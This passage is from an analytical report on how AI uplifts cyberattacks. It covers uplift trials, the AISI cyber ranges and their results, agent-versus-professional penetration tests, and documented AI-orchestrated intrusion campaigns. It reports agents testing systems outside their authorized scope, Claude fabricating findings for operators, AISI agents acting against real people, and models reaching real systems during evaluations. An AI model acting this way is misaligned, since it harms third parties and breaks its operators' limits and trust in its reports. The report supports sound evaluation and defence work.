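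Scoring explains another part of the gap. Hong's main measure required success at three tasks in a row, while Zhang averaged scores over many separate questions. But even for a single typical task, Hong estimated a 1.4-fold gain, compared with more than threefold in Zhang's study.

Cyberattacks are closer to the written tasks in this respect, because nearly all the work happens on a computer. But RAND's novices had only chatbots, so they still had to do most of that work themselves.

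### Who gains most

RAND's tentative evidence that novices gain most seems to conflict with results from Hack The Box, which runs online security training and competitions. In November 2025 it held a 72-hour competition with 36 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which teams must retrieve a hidden string. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing for security executives, compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams without AI. Among the top 5% of teams, those with AI solved challenges about four times faster. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

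The conflict largely disappears when we compare challenges solved instead of speed. With AI, the solve rate was 3.2 times as high across all teams, but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5%. So weaker teams gained more in challenges solved, as in RAND's trial, and strong teams gained more in speed. AI may have given beginners some expertise they lacked while mainly saving experts labor.

Neither figure is strong evidence, because the teams chose whether to enter with AI. Teams that had connected an agent to the competition's systems may already have been more skilled or more committed. Hack The Box also sorted teams into skill levels by their ranking in the competition itself, so a mediocre team that did very well because of AI would count as an elite AI team. The top 5% of 120 teams is only six teams, so the fourfold speed advantage depends on very few of them.

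Hack The Box arrived at the 3.2 figure by calculating the ratio of solve rates for each challenge and then averaging the ratios. A challenge that 1% of ordinary teams and 10% of AI teams solved would contribute a ratio of 10, and could outweigh several challenges on which the groups were nearly equal. Counting teams that solved at least one challenge gives a smaller advantage. Of the 120 AI teams, 87 did so, compared with 441 of the 958 others, which makes the ratio of the two rates about 1.6.

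Even the direction of the average speed effect is unclear. The briefing reports a 43% speed advantage for AI teams across all teams that solved a challenge, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells training and uses the briefing to advise companies to teach staff to direct and check AI agents. That doesn't make the data wrong, but it is a reason to be wary of a headline that favors trained users when its own solve rates show the largest gains among lower-performing teams.

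### A randomized trial with agents

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned access to the kind of agent that RAND's participants lacked. They recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorized attempt to break into a network and report its weaknesses. They paired participants who had similar experience of such tests, then drew lots within each pair to decide who could use Claude Code, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours and an identical copy of the network.

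The participants with AI found an average of 15.3 weaknesses, against 5.6 for the others, and had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs. All 40 got into the outer part of the network, which faced the internet, but 13 of the 20 people with AI also found weaknesses in the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. By the formula above, detecting a difference that large (65% against 15%) takes only about 14 people per group, so 20 per group was enough. AI did not help everyone equally, and the highest individual score went to someone without AI.

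Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone on the same network. It scored 76, above the average of 66 for people using AI, but it never reached the internal network, so it's hard to say whether the people added anything. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, AI alone and people with AI. They propose a "synergy" ratio, which divides the result of a person with AI by the better of the two separate results. The ratio is below one for total score, which suggests that the people lowered the agent's score, but they seem to have been essential for reaching the internal network. The agent ran only once, though, and seven of the 20 people with AI didn't get that far either. An agent that got there just as often on its own would still fail in a single run about a third of the time.

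According to the logs, all 20 participants started by handing the whole task to the agent, then stepped in 1,131 times in total, or about 57 times each. In nearly half of these interventions, they told the agent what to do next, and in about a fifth they restricted or stopped it. The largest share came after the first break-in, when participants were trying to extend the attack. Directing the agent in this way is orchestration, so the trial gives some support to the idea that orchestration matters. But the trial had no group of complete beginners, so it can't show whether a good manager without technical judgment would have done as well.

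People using AI had trouble keeping their tests within the authorized area. Fifteen of the 20 tested systems outside it, compared with two of the 20 people without AI. Criminals have no authorized area, but an agent that enters systems they didn't intend to access could expose them if they are trying to stay hidden in a network for months.

Whether a person helps an agent seems to depend on the task. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 participants in a 24-hour university competition and found that vague instructions from people often limited the results more than the AI's reasoning did. An agent working alone would have come second. The competition had no randomized control group, but Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in biology, where AI models alone often did better than novices using them. Both studies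 used set problems with definite answers. People may have more to add in an open network, where someone has to decide which problem to work on.

### Problems of validity

Even a perfectly randomized trial can measure the wrong thing. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine recurring problems from interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. Most of these problems occur in the trials above.

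| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks cover only some of the possible routes | A lack of uplift on three attack chains doesn't rule out uplift on others |
| The result depends on what the control group may use | Hong's control group had the internet, including videos it found very useful |
| Participants aren't real attackers | 81% of Hong's participants were undergraduates |
| Skill with AI varies and improves over time | 40% of Hong's AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine |
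| The AI changes during the trial | Hong's AI group received two new models partway through |
| Control participants use AI anyway, or learn from people who have it | Four of Hong's 76 control participants admitted to using AI |
| Participants know whether they have AI | Their expectations may change how hard they try |
| Researchers keep methods secret | Of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, three were unlikely ever to appear in public |
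| Results go out of date | RAND tested the chatbots of 2025, and a repeat would need new participants |

Paskov and colleagues regard changes to the AI during a study as the problem most specific to this field. A drug stays the same throughout a medical trial, but a company can update a model without telling the researchers. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests. Interviewees also worried about realism, and one asked, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

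Several of these problems lower the estimate. Control participants who secretly use AI make the groups more alike, and people who are new to AI get less out of it than they would after six months of practice. A trial that starts when a model is new can also underestimate its eventual effect, because outsiders may take months to build tools that make the model more useful. Luca Righetti, a senior author on Hong's trial, makes this point in a commentary for METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. Other problems could raise the estimate. People with AI may try harder because they believe it will work, and an unrealistically easy target could let them finish an attack that would stall on a well-defended network.

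Trials are also slow. Righetti writes that the biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and that AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti suggests running trials regularly, perhaps two a year, to check whether cheaper automated tests still predict what people can do.

### Testing a hypothesis or describing behavior

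Some researchers doubt that uplift trials should aim for a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center. They randomly split ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology into two groups of five and gave them a three-day procedure to carry out. One group had ChatGPT and the internet, and the other had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a result at least this favorable to it would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

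They concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies" because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and because success is too hard to measure. They prefer detailed records of what participants do at each stage, including the number and type of their mistakes. They observed, for example, that an early version of the AI system kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. This error suggests both why AI fails beginners and what a future model might fix, but comparing completion rates would not have revealed it.

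Trials use randomization and large groups to deal with variation between people. If participants differ greatly, a researcher who watches five of them work with AI and five without can easily mistake one person's talent for an effect of the technology. Recording their mistakes in detail doesn't solve this, because the more behaviors the researcher records, the more differences will appear by chance.

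Vaccaro and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion to the Los Alamos team. They argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm, so they want trials to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter. They also want anyone who reports no effect to show that the true effect lies within limits set in advance. In the earlier example of a rise from 20% to 38%, increasing power from 80% to 95% raises the number of people needed per group from 98 to about 162.

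*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* partly agrees with the Los Alamos argument, since it asks researchers to estimate an effect's size and uncertainty, not only whether it is significant. But it also sets a much stricter significance threshold for new causal claims, 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. This guards against false alarms, which Vaccaro and colleagues consider the lesser danger. A threshold suited to establishing a scientific finding may be too strict for deciding whether to add a safeguard.

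The two approaches are compatible. Hong and colleagues registered a main hypothesis in advance and also tracked each step, and the step data were more informative because so few people completed the workflow. Description may be more useful than hypothesis testing in the dispute over bottlenecks. Readers can't tell from a completion rate whether the problem was missing expertise or poor orchestration, but a record of every human intervention, like the one Yu and colleagues kept, at least shows where people were still doing the work.

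### Teams, weeks of effort and live defenders

No randomized trial has yet tested anything close to a sustained operation. Participants in all these trials worked alone, while the criminal group in RAND's OC3 category has the equivalent of ten experienced professionals. AI might help a team less than an individual, because teammates already cover each other's gaps, or it might help a team more, because it takes over some of the coordination. Trials with teams would be far more expensive. If a researcher randomizes whole teams, each team counts roughly as one participant, so the earlier example would need 98 teams per group instead of 98 people. With two groups and five people per team, that is 980 participants. Righetti adds that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when the task is new.

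Cyber trials have also been short. An eight-hour trial can test whether participants can break into a system, but not whether they can keep access for months. Hong's trial shows that researchers can keep novices working for eight weeks and let them make as many attempts as they like. However, its tasks were largely separate, and nobody was trying to make the participants fail.

Adding live defenders would be the largest change. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests in which people detect and counter the attack, but warn that these are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Because defenders also have AI, a trial of its effect on the contest would have to vary who has it on both sides, which means four combinations instead of two. An attacker's uplift could be large against defenders without AI and disappear once they had it too.

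## Autonomous capability: what exercises in simulated and live networks have found

Exercises with AI agents measure autonomous capability, which is what a system can do when a person only starts it. Researchers give an agent a goal, some tools and a network to attack, then record how far it gets.

If an agent completes an attack alone, anyone with the same agent could in principle start the same attack, however little they know. A failure is less informative, because a person might be able to help the agent past the step that stopped it. Yu and colleagues' agent, for example, reached the internal network only when people directed it.

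### Single skills and linked steps

A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill in a self-contained system. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines, where an agent needs the result of one step to attempt the next. Ranges therefore test whether an agent can link steps, keep track of what it has learned and find another way when something fails.

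A model can be much better at single skills than at linking them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers tests that the company ran with OpenAI. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an average success rate of 94% on self-contained network attacks but only 27% on multi-stage scenarios. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the attacks and 59% on the scenarios.

As in the earlier five-step illustration, even small failure rates add up. An attack with 21 steps and a 94% success rate at each would succeed about 27% of the time. This matches Irregular's figures only by coincidence, since the scenarios also differ from the single tasks in other ways. One retry of each failed step would raise the overall success rate to about 93%, so a test that leaves out recovery can badly underestimate an agent's ability.

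### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI has tested many models on the same two ranges, so the results are a good record of progress. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to stealing data from a protected database, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment.

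The score is the number of steps the agent completes, averaged over several runs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from The Last Ones, groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores those instead. These tests used a standard agent that alternated between reasoning and using security tools. When a run grew too long for the model to read in full, software condensed the earlier part.

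Each run also has a token budget, which limits how much the agent can read, think and try. Tokens are the short pieces of text, usually a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes. The results below for The Last Ones come from AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and from its April evaluation of Mythos Preview.

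| Model | Token budget | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | About 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 steps on average; complete attack in 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Up to 100 million | Complete attack in 3 of 10 runs |
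| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Up to 100 million | Complete attack in 6 of 10 runs |

Individual runs varied widely around these averages. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps includes three complete runs of 32, so its other seven runs averaged about 18. The rise from three completions to six could also be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still come out at least that far ahead about 18% of the time.

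The results on Cooling Tower are better evidence that the later version of Mythos Preview had improved. It solved the range in 3 of 10 runs, and no model had solved it before. The newest models in AISI's earlier study, which ran to February 2026, completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the range's seven steps. The April version of Mythos Preview had also failed, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure is little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

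By the summer of 2026, The Last Ones was becoming too easy for the best models. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the full simulation in AISI's tests. Models that anyone can download lagged behind. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier.

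That lag affects who can run an operation, because a company can monitor and ban the users of a model it hosts, but nobody can do that with a downloaded copy. If a seven-month lag held, a downloadable model would have been able to complete The Last Ones by about November 2026. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring.

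### More computing, with no more skill from the operator

The most important result for the dispute over bottlenecks is AISI's finding that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. This required "no specific technical sophistication from the operator", who only has to raise the limit and pay for the extra tokens.

AISI describes the relationship as log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in the budget adds roughly the same number of steps. For Claude Opus 4.6, the two averages in the table give approximately:

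steps completed = 9.8 + 6 × log₁₀(token budget ÷ 10 million)

Two points can't establish a curve, but they show the scale of the effect. Ten times as much computing added about six steps, while 18 months of new models had added about eight at a fixed budget. If the pattern held that far, Opus 4.6 would need about 50 billion tokens to complete all 32 steps, or 500 times the largest budget AISI tested. Mythos Preview completed the attack within the existing budget because it was a better model.

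The budget also affects how to interpret older results. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do. An agent that failed with a small budget may have stopped too early, and a determined attacker would have let it continue.

It's less clear what this means for orchestration. On AISI's ranges, people choose the goal, and the agent divides the work, links the steps and corrects course. If a larger budget gets the agent further, money can replace some of the human direction that Guru and colleagues regard as the new dividing line between attackers. Someone who is bad at steering an agent could compensate by letting it run longer and try more things.

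But the score doesn't show how the agent used the extra tokens. It may have used them to work out a difficult technical step, which is expertise, or to notice that its plan was failing and make another, which is orchestration. AISI has the same difficulty explaining failures. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the technical ability for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

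The exercises also did not compare an agent working alone with the same agent directed by a person. So while they show that agents can do a good deal of orchestration, they do not show that human direction has stopped being valuable.

### Zero Energy and the problem of the planted route

AISI's designers deliberately placed weaknesses in The Last Ones, so they knew that a route to the goal existed. A real network may have no such route, and planted flaws may be unusually easy for a model to recognize. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a consultancy's test in which every model scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, while all nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of software. The consultancy also reported that Anthropic's frontier models did spot the genuine flaw, which is hard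 to reconcile with the zeros. Even so, the models did far better on the planted flaw than on the genuine one.

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, had no planted attack route. It simulates a company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its protections include security software on individual machines (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The agents had to gain administrative control of the research section and received no guidance beyond that objective.

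AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Twelve successes in 12 runs are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had nearly completed The Last Ones. A high score on a range with planted weaknesses was therefore a poor guide to performance on a network without them.

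GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours in its median run, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6. Both models formed hypotheses about the systems they encountered, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

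This is the strongest evidence so far that an agent can coordinate an intrusion as well as carry out its steps. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical", its highest level, if the model can devise and execute new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". (A model can also qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems by itself.) AISI believes its results support this rating. A person using such a model would still have to choose the target and the goal, but could let the model plan the intrusion.

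Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI had meant the agents to start outside the protected network, but a configuration error let them reach internal systems immediately, though they still had no login details. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares this to starting with a foothold gained by an earlier intruder. AISI had also turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and had not installed the latest updates. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the agents less to search but also fewer ways in.

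AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The results show what the models can do, but someone with an ordinary account would not get the same help.

Zero Energy was better protected than AISI's earlier ranges, but Irregular's results suggest that it shouldn't be treated as equivalent to the best-defended systems in the world. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges that involved real software and hardware and also had no planted flaws. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest tier, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

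### Agents and professionals on a live network

Testing on a real network avoids the concern that simulations are too simple. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (December 2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues reported a test on a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for vulnerabilities for up to ten hours. They gave the same task to several existing agents and to ARTEMIS, their own system, in which a supervising agent creates other agents, assigns them tasks and checks their findings.

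Each valid finding earned points for technical complexity and severity, with 8 points for a critical vulnerability and 1 for a minor observation. The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second overall, with 95.2 points against 111.4 for the best professional. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. It would have come second on severity alone and third on complexity alone, so its rank doesn't depend much on how the two scores were combined. The other version, which ran entirely on GPT-5, beat five of the ten professionals.

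ARTEMIS also provides a rare test of how much scaffolding matters. GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, an agent built for security research. But on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 did nearly as well in CyAgent (45.9%) as in ARTEMIS (48.6%). Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS helps a model plan and carry out long tasks, but doesn't add to its security knowledge. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after just under two hours, while ARTEMIS could keep working for the full session.

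If those differences are reliable, coordination had a large effect on results when the model stayed the same. This supports the idea that orchestration is a bottleneck, but it doesn't show that human direction is scarce, because software supplied the orchestration and Lin and colleagues have released that software for anyone to use. The comparison covers only one session per system on the live network, so chance could account for some of the gaps.

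The team chose four vulnerabilities that the professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail. With hints, it found each at least once. Lin and colleagues infer that it mainly struggled to recognize where to look, and could usually do the technical work once it knew. A person with good judgment about promising targets could therefore have improved its results without doing any of that work.

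ARTEMIS could investigate as many as eight leads at once, while one of the professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. The best professionals were more likely to use one discovery to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report a finding and move on. ARTEMIS also submitted more false findings, which an inexperienced operator might well believe. In one case, it had mistaken a failed login for a successful one.

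Lin and colleagues call their set-up the most realistic in the field, but the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. A member of the research team also watched the agents throughout and could stop them. The test used models from 2025, so the results probably understate what a similar system could do now.

Agents have attacked live systems since then, sometimes when nobody intended it. AISI used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud platform, and all of them found problems worth fixing. Exploiting one weakness required five linked steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Most got in by basic means, according to *AI is set to help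 cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

These accidents show that agents' abilities carry over to at least some real systems, but we can't calculate a success rate from them because nobody chose the targets or counted the failures. They have also made realistic testing harder. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which the institute's agents used internet access to take sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access. On Zero Energy, the agents had no internet access, although a real attacker would.

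### The missing defenders

The most serious objection to treating these exercises as evidence about sustained operations is that they involved almost no active defense. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the agents. Zero Energy added automated protection, but no people or AI systems investigated or responded to alerts. Thesis9 points out that the test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access.

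On an undefended range, a noisy agent can get the same perfect score as a careful one, because no defender is there to detect it. Suppose a defended network requires a 32-step attack, and each step has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then ends the attack. Even an agent that makes no technical mistakes would have only a 0.95^32, or about 19%, chance of finishing. If the risk at each step were 1%, the chance would be about 72%.

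Defenders may also reduce the benefit of more computing. A larger token budget helps partly by letting the agent try again after a failure, which only uses up tokens on an undefended range but may attract attention on a defended network. The gain of up to 59% could therefore be much smaller in a real attack, unless the agent used the extra tokens to think before acting.

Some evidence suggests that evasion is a weak point. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol at almost everything, but its success rate on evasion tasks was 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. Irregular's whole set of self-contained challenges had only 22 tasks, so this is weak evidence about evasion in general. *AgentCyberRange* found that agents left warning signals when they faced defenses, and that their results varied greatly between runs. Its results date from June 2026, before either Astra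 model was released.

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested AI attackers against active AI defenders. The attacker always used Claude Opus 4.6. The defender had 30 minutes to strengthen the network before the attack, and then monitored it, blocked connections and locked accounts. Each session lasted about six hours in total. On a simulated company network, the attacker won all ten sessions and took over between two and twelve machines. On a simulated military network, all ten sessions ended in a successful defense or a stalemate.

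The company sessions show that an active defender doesn't necessarily stop an agent. In eight of the ten, the attackers took over the defenders' management software without being told to. But those contests were effectively over within two or three hours, so they show little about whether an agent can keep access for weeks. The defenders were also AI agents, and experienced human staff might have done better or worse.

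The military results may be due to the network rather than the defenders. In the group's earlier work, an AI attacker with no opposition needed about 48 hours to take over a military-grade range completely, compared with four hours for a company network. An attacker with five and a half hours might therefore have failed even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped, because the attackers had run out of options and were repeating the same scans. No sessions were run without a defender to test this.

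The group's earlier experiments did compare defended and undefended ranges, and AI defenders reduced the attackers' success rate by 0% to 55%, depending on the set-up. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplies security AI, including one of the two defender models in the later study.

AISI announced in April 2026 that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring, security software on individual machines and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has the security software but no real-time incident response. Zero Energy's next version will test starting points outside and inside the network separately, to distinguish the ability to break in from the ability to move around afterward. Zorz reports that AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, but expects that a person steering the agent could improve the results.

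Even tests on a well-defended range would leave open whether agents can sustain an operation over a long period. The slower Astra model's median run lasted less than two days, and agents may behave differently when they have to resume work after weeks of inactivity or regain lost access. This could matter less to some attackers, because an agent that finishes in five hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in its fastest run, may achieve its goal before anyone responds. But a spy who wants to read a government's mail for a year has to keep access for that long.

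Attacking many targets at once may require less of each agent than sustaining one long operation. Someone who can start one agent with a brief instruction can start fifty, each against a different target, and none has to run for weeks. The exercises on undefended networks are most relevant to this kind of operation, because the operator can choose poorly defended targets and abandon any that prove difficult. But researchers ran their agents against one network at a time, so the results don't show how well one person could choose fifty targets, keep the attacks from exposing one another and use what the agents obtained.

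## Documented operations: what single cases can establish

Real attackers have used AI agents against far more than fifty targets, and some left records good enough for investigators to reconstruct what happened. Such a reconstruction proves that an operation of that kind is possible. If one person with AI agents broke into the websites of a hundred companies, then one person can do that, whatever the results of trials and simulations.

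How much a case proves depends on which facts investigators can establish. To support Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, a case must show that the attacker lacked skill, that the attack was sophisticated, and that AI supplied the missing skill. Investigators usually know a lot about the attack because it left traces, but they often know little about the attacker beyond a nickname and a language. If they don't know how skilled the attacker was, the case proves only that somebody could carry out the attack.

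Without a control group, an investigator's statement that an operation would once have needed a whole team is an expert judgment about something that didn't happen. A single case also can't show how common such operations are, because nobody knows how many other people tried the same thing and failed, or succeeded without anyone noticing.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case is a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins. If that means four or five, about one target in seven was breached. Anthropic doesn't give the number of operators or the length of the campaign,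 though some sessions continued over several days.

The operators had built a framework around Claude Code that did much of the orchestration. Once a person had chosen and entered a target, the framework divided the attack into small tasks, assigned them to Claude agents, tracked the results and moved from one phase to the next. People also made the three riskiest decisions: whether to go from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen credentials to get further into a network, and which data to take and keep.

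Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work, based on the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but it doesn't explain what it counted. In one worked example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and preparing a way into a system, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving it. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting data, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. If Anthropic counted time, and the shorter human times go with the shorter AI times and the longer with the longer, the human share in these examples was only about 3 to 5%, not the 10 to 20% the estimate implies. Counting requests would make the human share smaller still, since the agents made several per second at their peak. The estimate is probably best read as an informed judgment rather than a measurement.

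Some human work probably falls outside the percentage, such as designing and building the framework before the first attack. Anthropic could also see only what happened on Claude, so it would have missed planning and analysis that the operators did elsewhere. It found signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer operations after the first round of spying. If so, the work that most resembles a sustained operation may have happened where Anthropic couldn't see it.

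Work that takes a small share of the hours can also require much of the skill. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. The percentage doesn't show whether a beginner could have done that checking.

Anthropic calls the group well-resourced and professionally coordinated. It infers that less experienced groups can now "potentially" run attacks on this scale, partly because the operators relied on ordinary, freely available security tools. The inference is reasonable, but the case only shows AI saving labor for people who were already capable.

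The case was still valuable as an existence proof. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, notes that evaluations at the time had found AI had only a limited ability to attack autonomously, and that researchers had shown multi-stage attacks only on cyber ranges. The campaign appears to be the first public example of AI autonomously carrying out such attacks against well-defended, real-world targets. The memo adds that the extent of the damage is not publicly known.

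### A less skilled attacker with many targets

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a much less capable attacker, a Russian-speaking person or very small group apparently motivated by money. The attacker compromised more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026, exploiting no flaw in the devices but getting in through basic lapses in how their owners had protected them. There were fewer than 600 victims, because some organizations owned several of the devices.

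AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker used AI to write tools, plan attacks and generate commands, and the resulting collection of software would normally have suggested a well-funded development team. In several organizations, the attacker took over the central account system and stole every password record in it. The attacker also targeted backups, which criminals often do before demanding a ransom.

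In their own notes, the attacker recorded repeated failures when they tried anything beyond the easiest routes. AI supplied technically correct commands, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan. They couldn't fix a failed attack or think of another approach. When they met a well-protected network, they moved on to an easier one.

AI gave the attacker programming ability they seem to have lacked, so it did more than save time. But they still lacked the judgment to recover from setbacks, which limited the targets they could attack. They compensated by attacking many targets. AWS concludes that the operation would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. This is plausible for the later stages but less obvious for the first break-ins, because automated tools could search the internet for poorly protected devices long before language models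 existed.

### One operator and 1,200 websites

By the autumn, agents were handling some of the recovery themselves. In *Inside Cairn* (2026), Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge describes finding more than 20 unprotected control panels for Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents. Attackers appeared to be using the panels, and anyone who found one could watch the agents work. Reuters also reviewed the activity of the most prolific user, a Chinese-speaking hacker, in a story that Claims Journal reprinted as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026).

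The hacker started on September 25 and had tried more than 1,200 online shopping sites by mid-October. The agents broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The hacker's instructions totaled fewer than 100 Chinese characters, and a successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated the cost of the AI at $5,000, or about $50 per success.

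Unlike most cases, this one includes a count of failures. About one attempt in 12 succeeded, or slightly more if some attacks were still running when Reuters looked. The agents also ran attacks in parallel. A hundred successes at 23 hours each total 2,300 hours, but three weeks contain only about 500, so on average between four and five of the eventual successes were under way at any moment. If the failures took just as long, the average would be about 55 attacks at once.

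In one attack, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application. They searched for related systems, found one with a subtle flaw and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they could run commands on it. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly 30 years, said, "It's not script kiddie stuff." Eight months earlier, Amazon's attacker had been unable to recover in this way. The two cases involved different targets and software, so they don't measure how much AI improved between them, but they show that the person in charge no longer always has to find another way in when an attack stalls.

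The brief instructions are also evidence against the idea that human orchestration is always scarce, because this hacker needed very little of it, at least for an operation that repeated the same kind of attack on many similar sites. The hacker's level of expertise is unknown. A professional can write a short prompt as easily as a beginner can, and these instructions set out preferred tactics, which suggests some knowledge.

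Breaking into a company's website is also different from breaking into its internal systems. The appliance maker SharkNinja said that the affected site held only product support information, and Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive data. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took, if any. On RAND's scale, one person working for a few weeks with less than $10,000 resembles OC2, though the number of victims is out of proportion to that level.

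Fagerland's panels could support a better test of the orchestration hypothesis. They show about two dozen attackers using the same software. One stole a large set of credit card data, and another tried to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. If investigators knew each attacker's skill and effort, they could see whether better direction explained the differences in results.

### Speed, scale and depth

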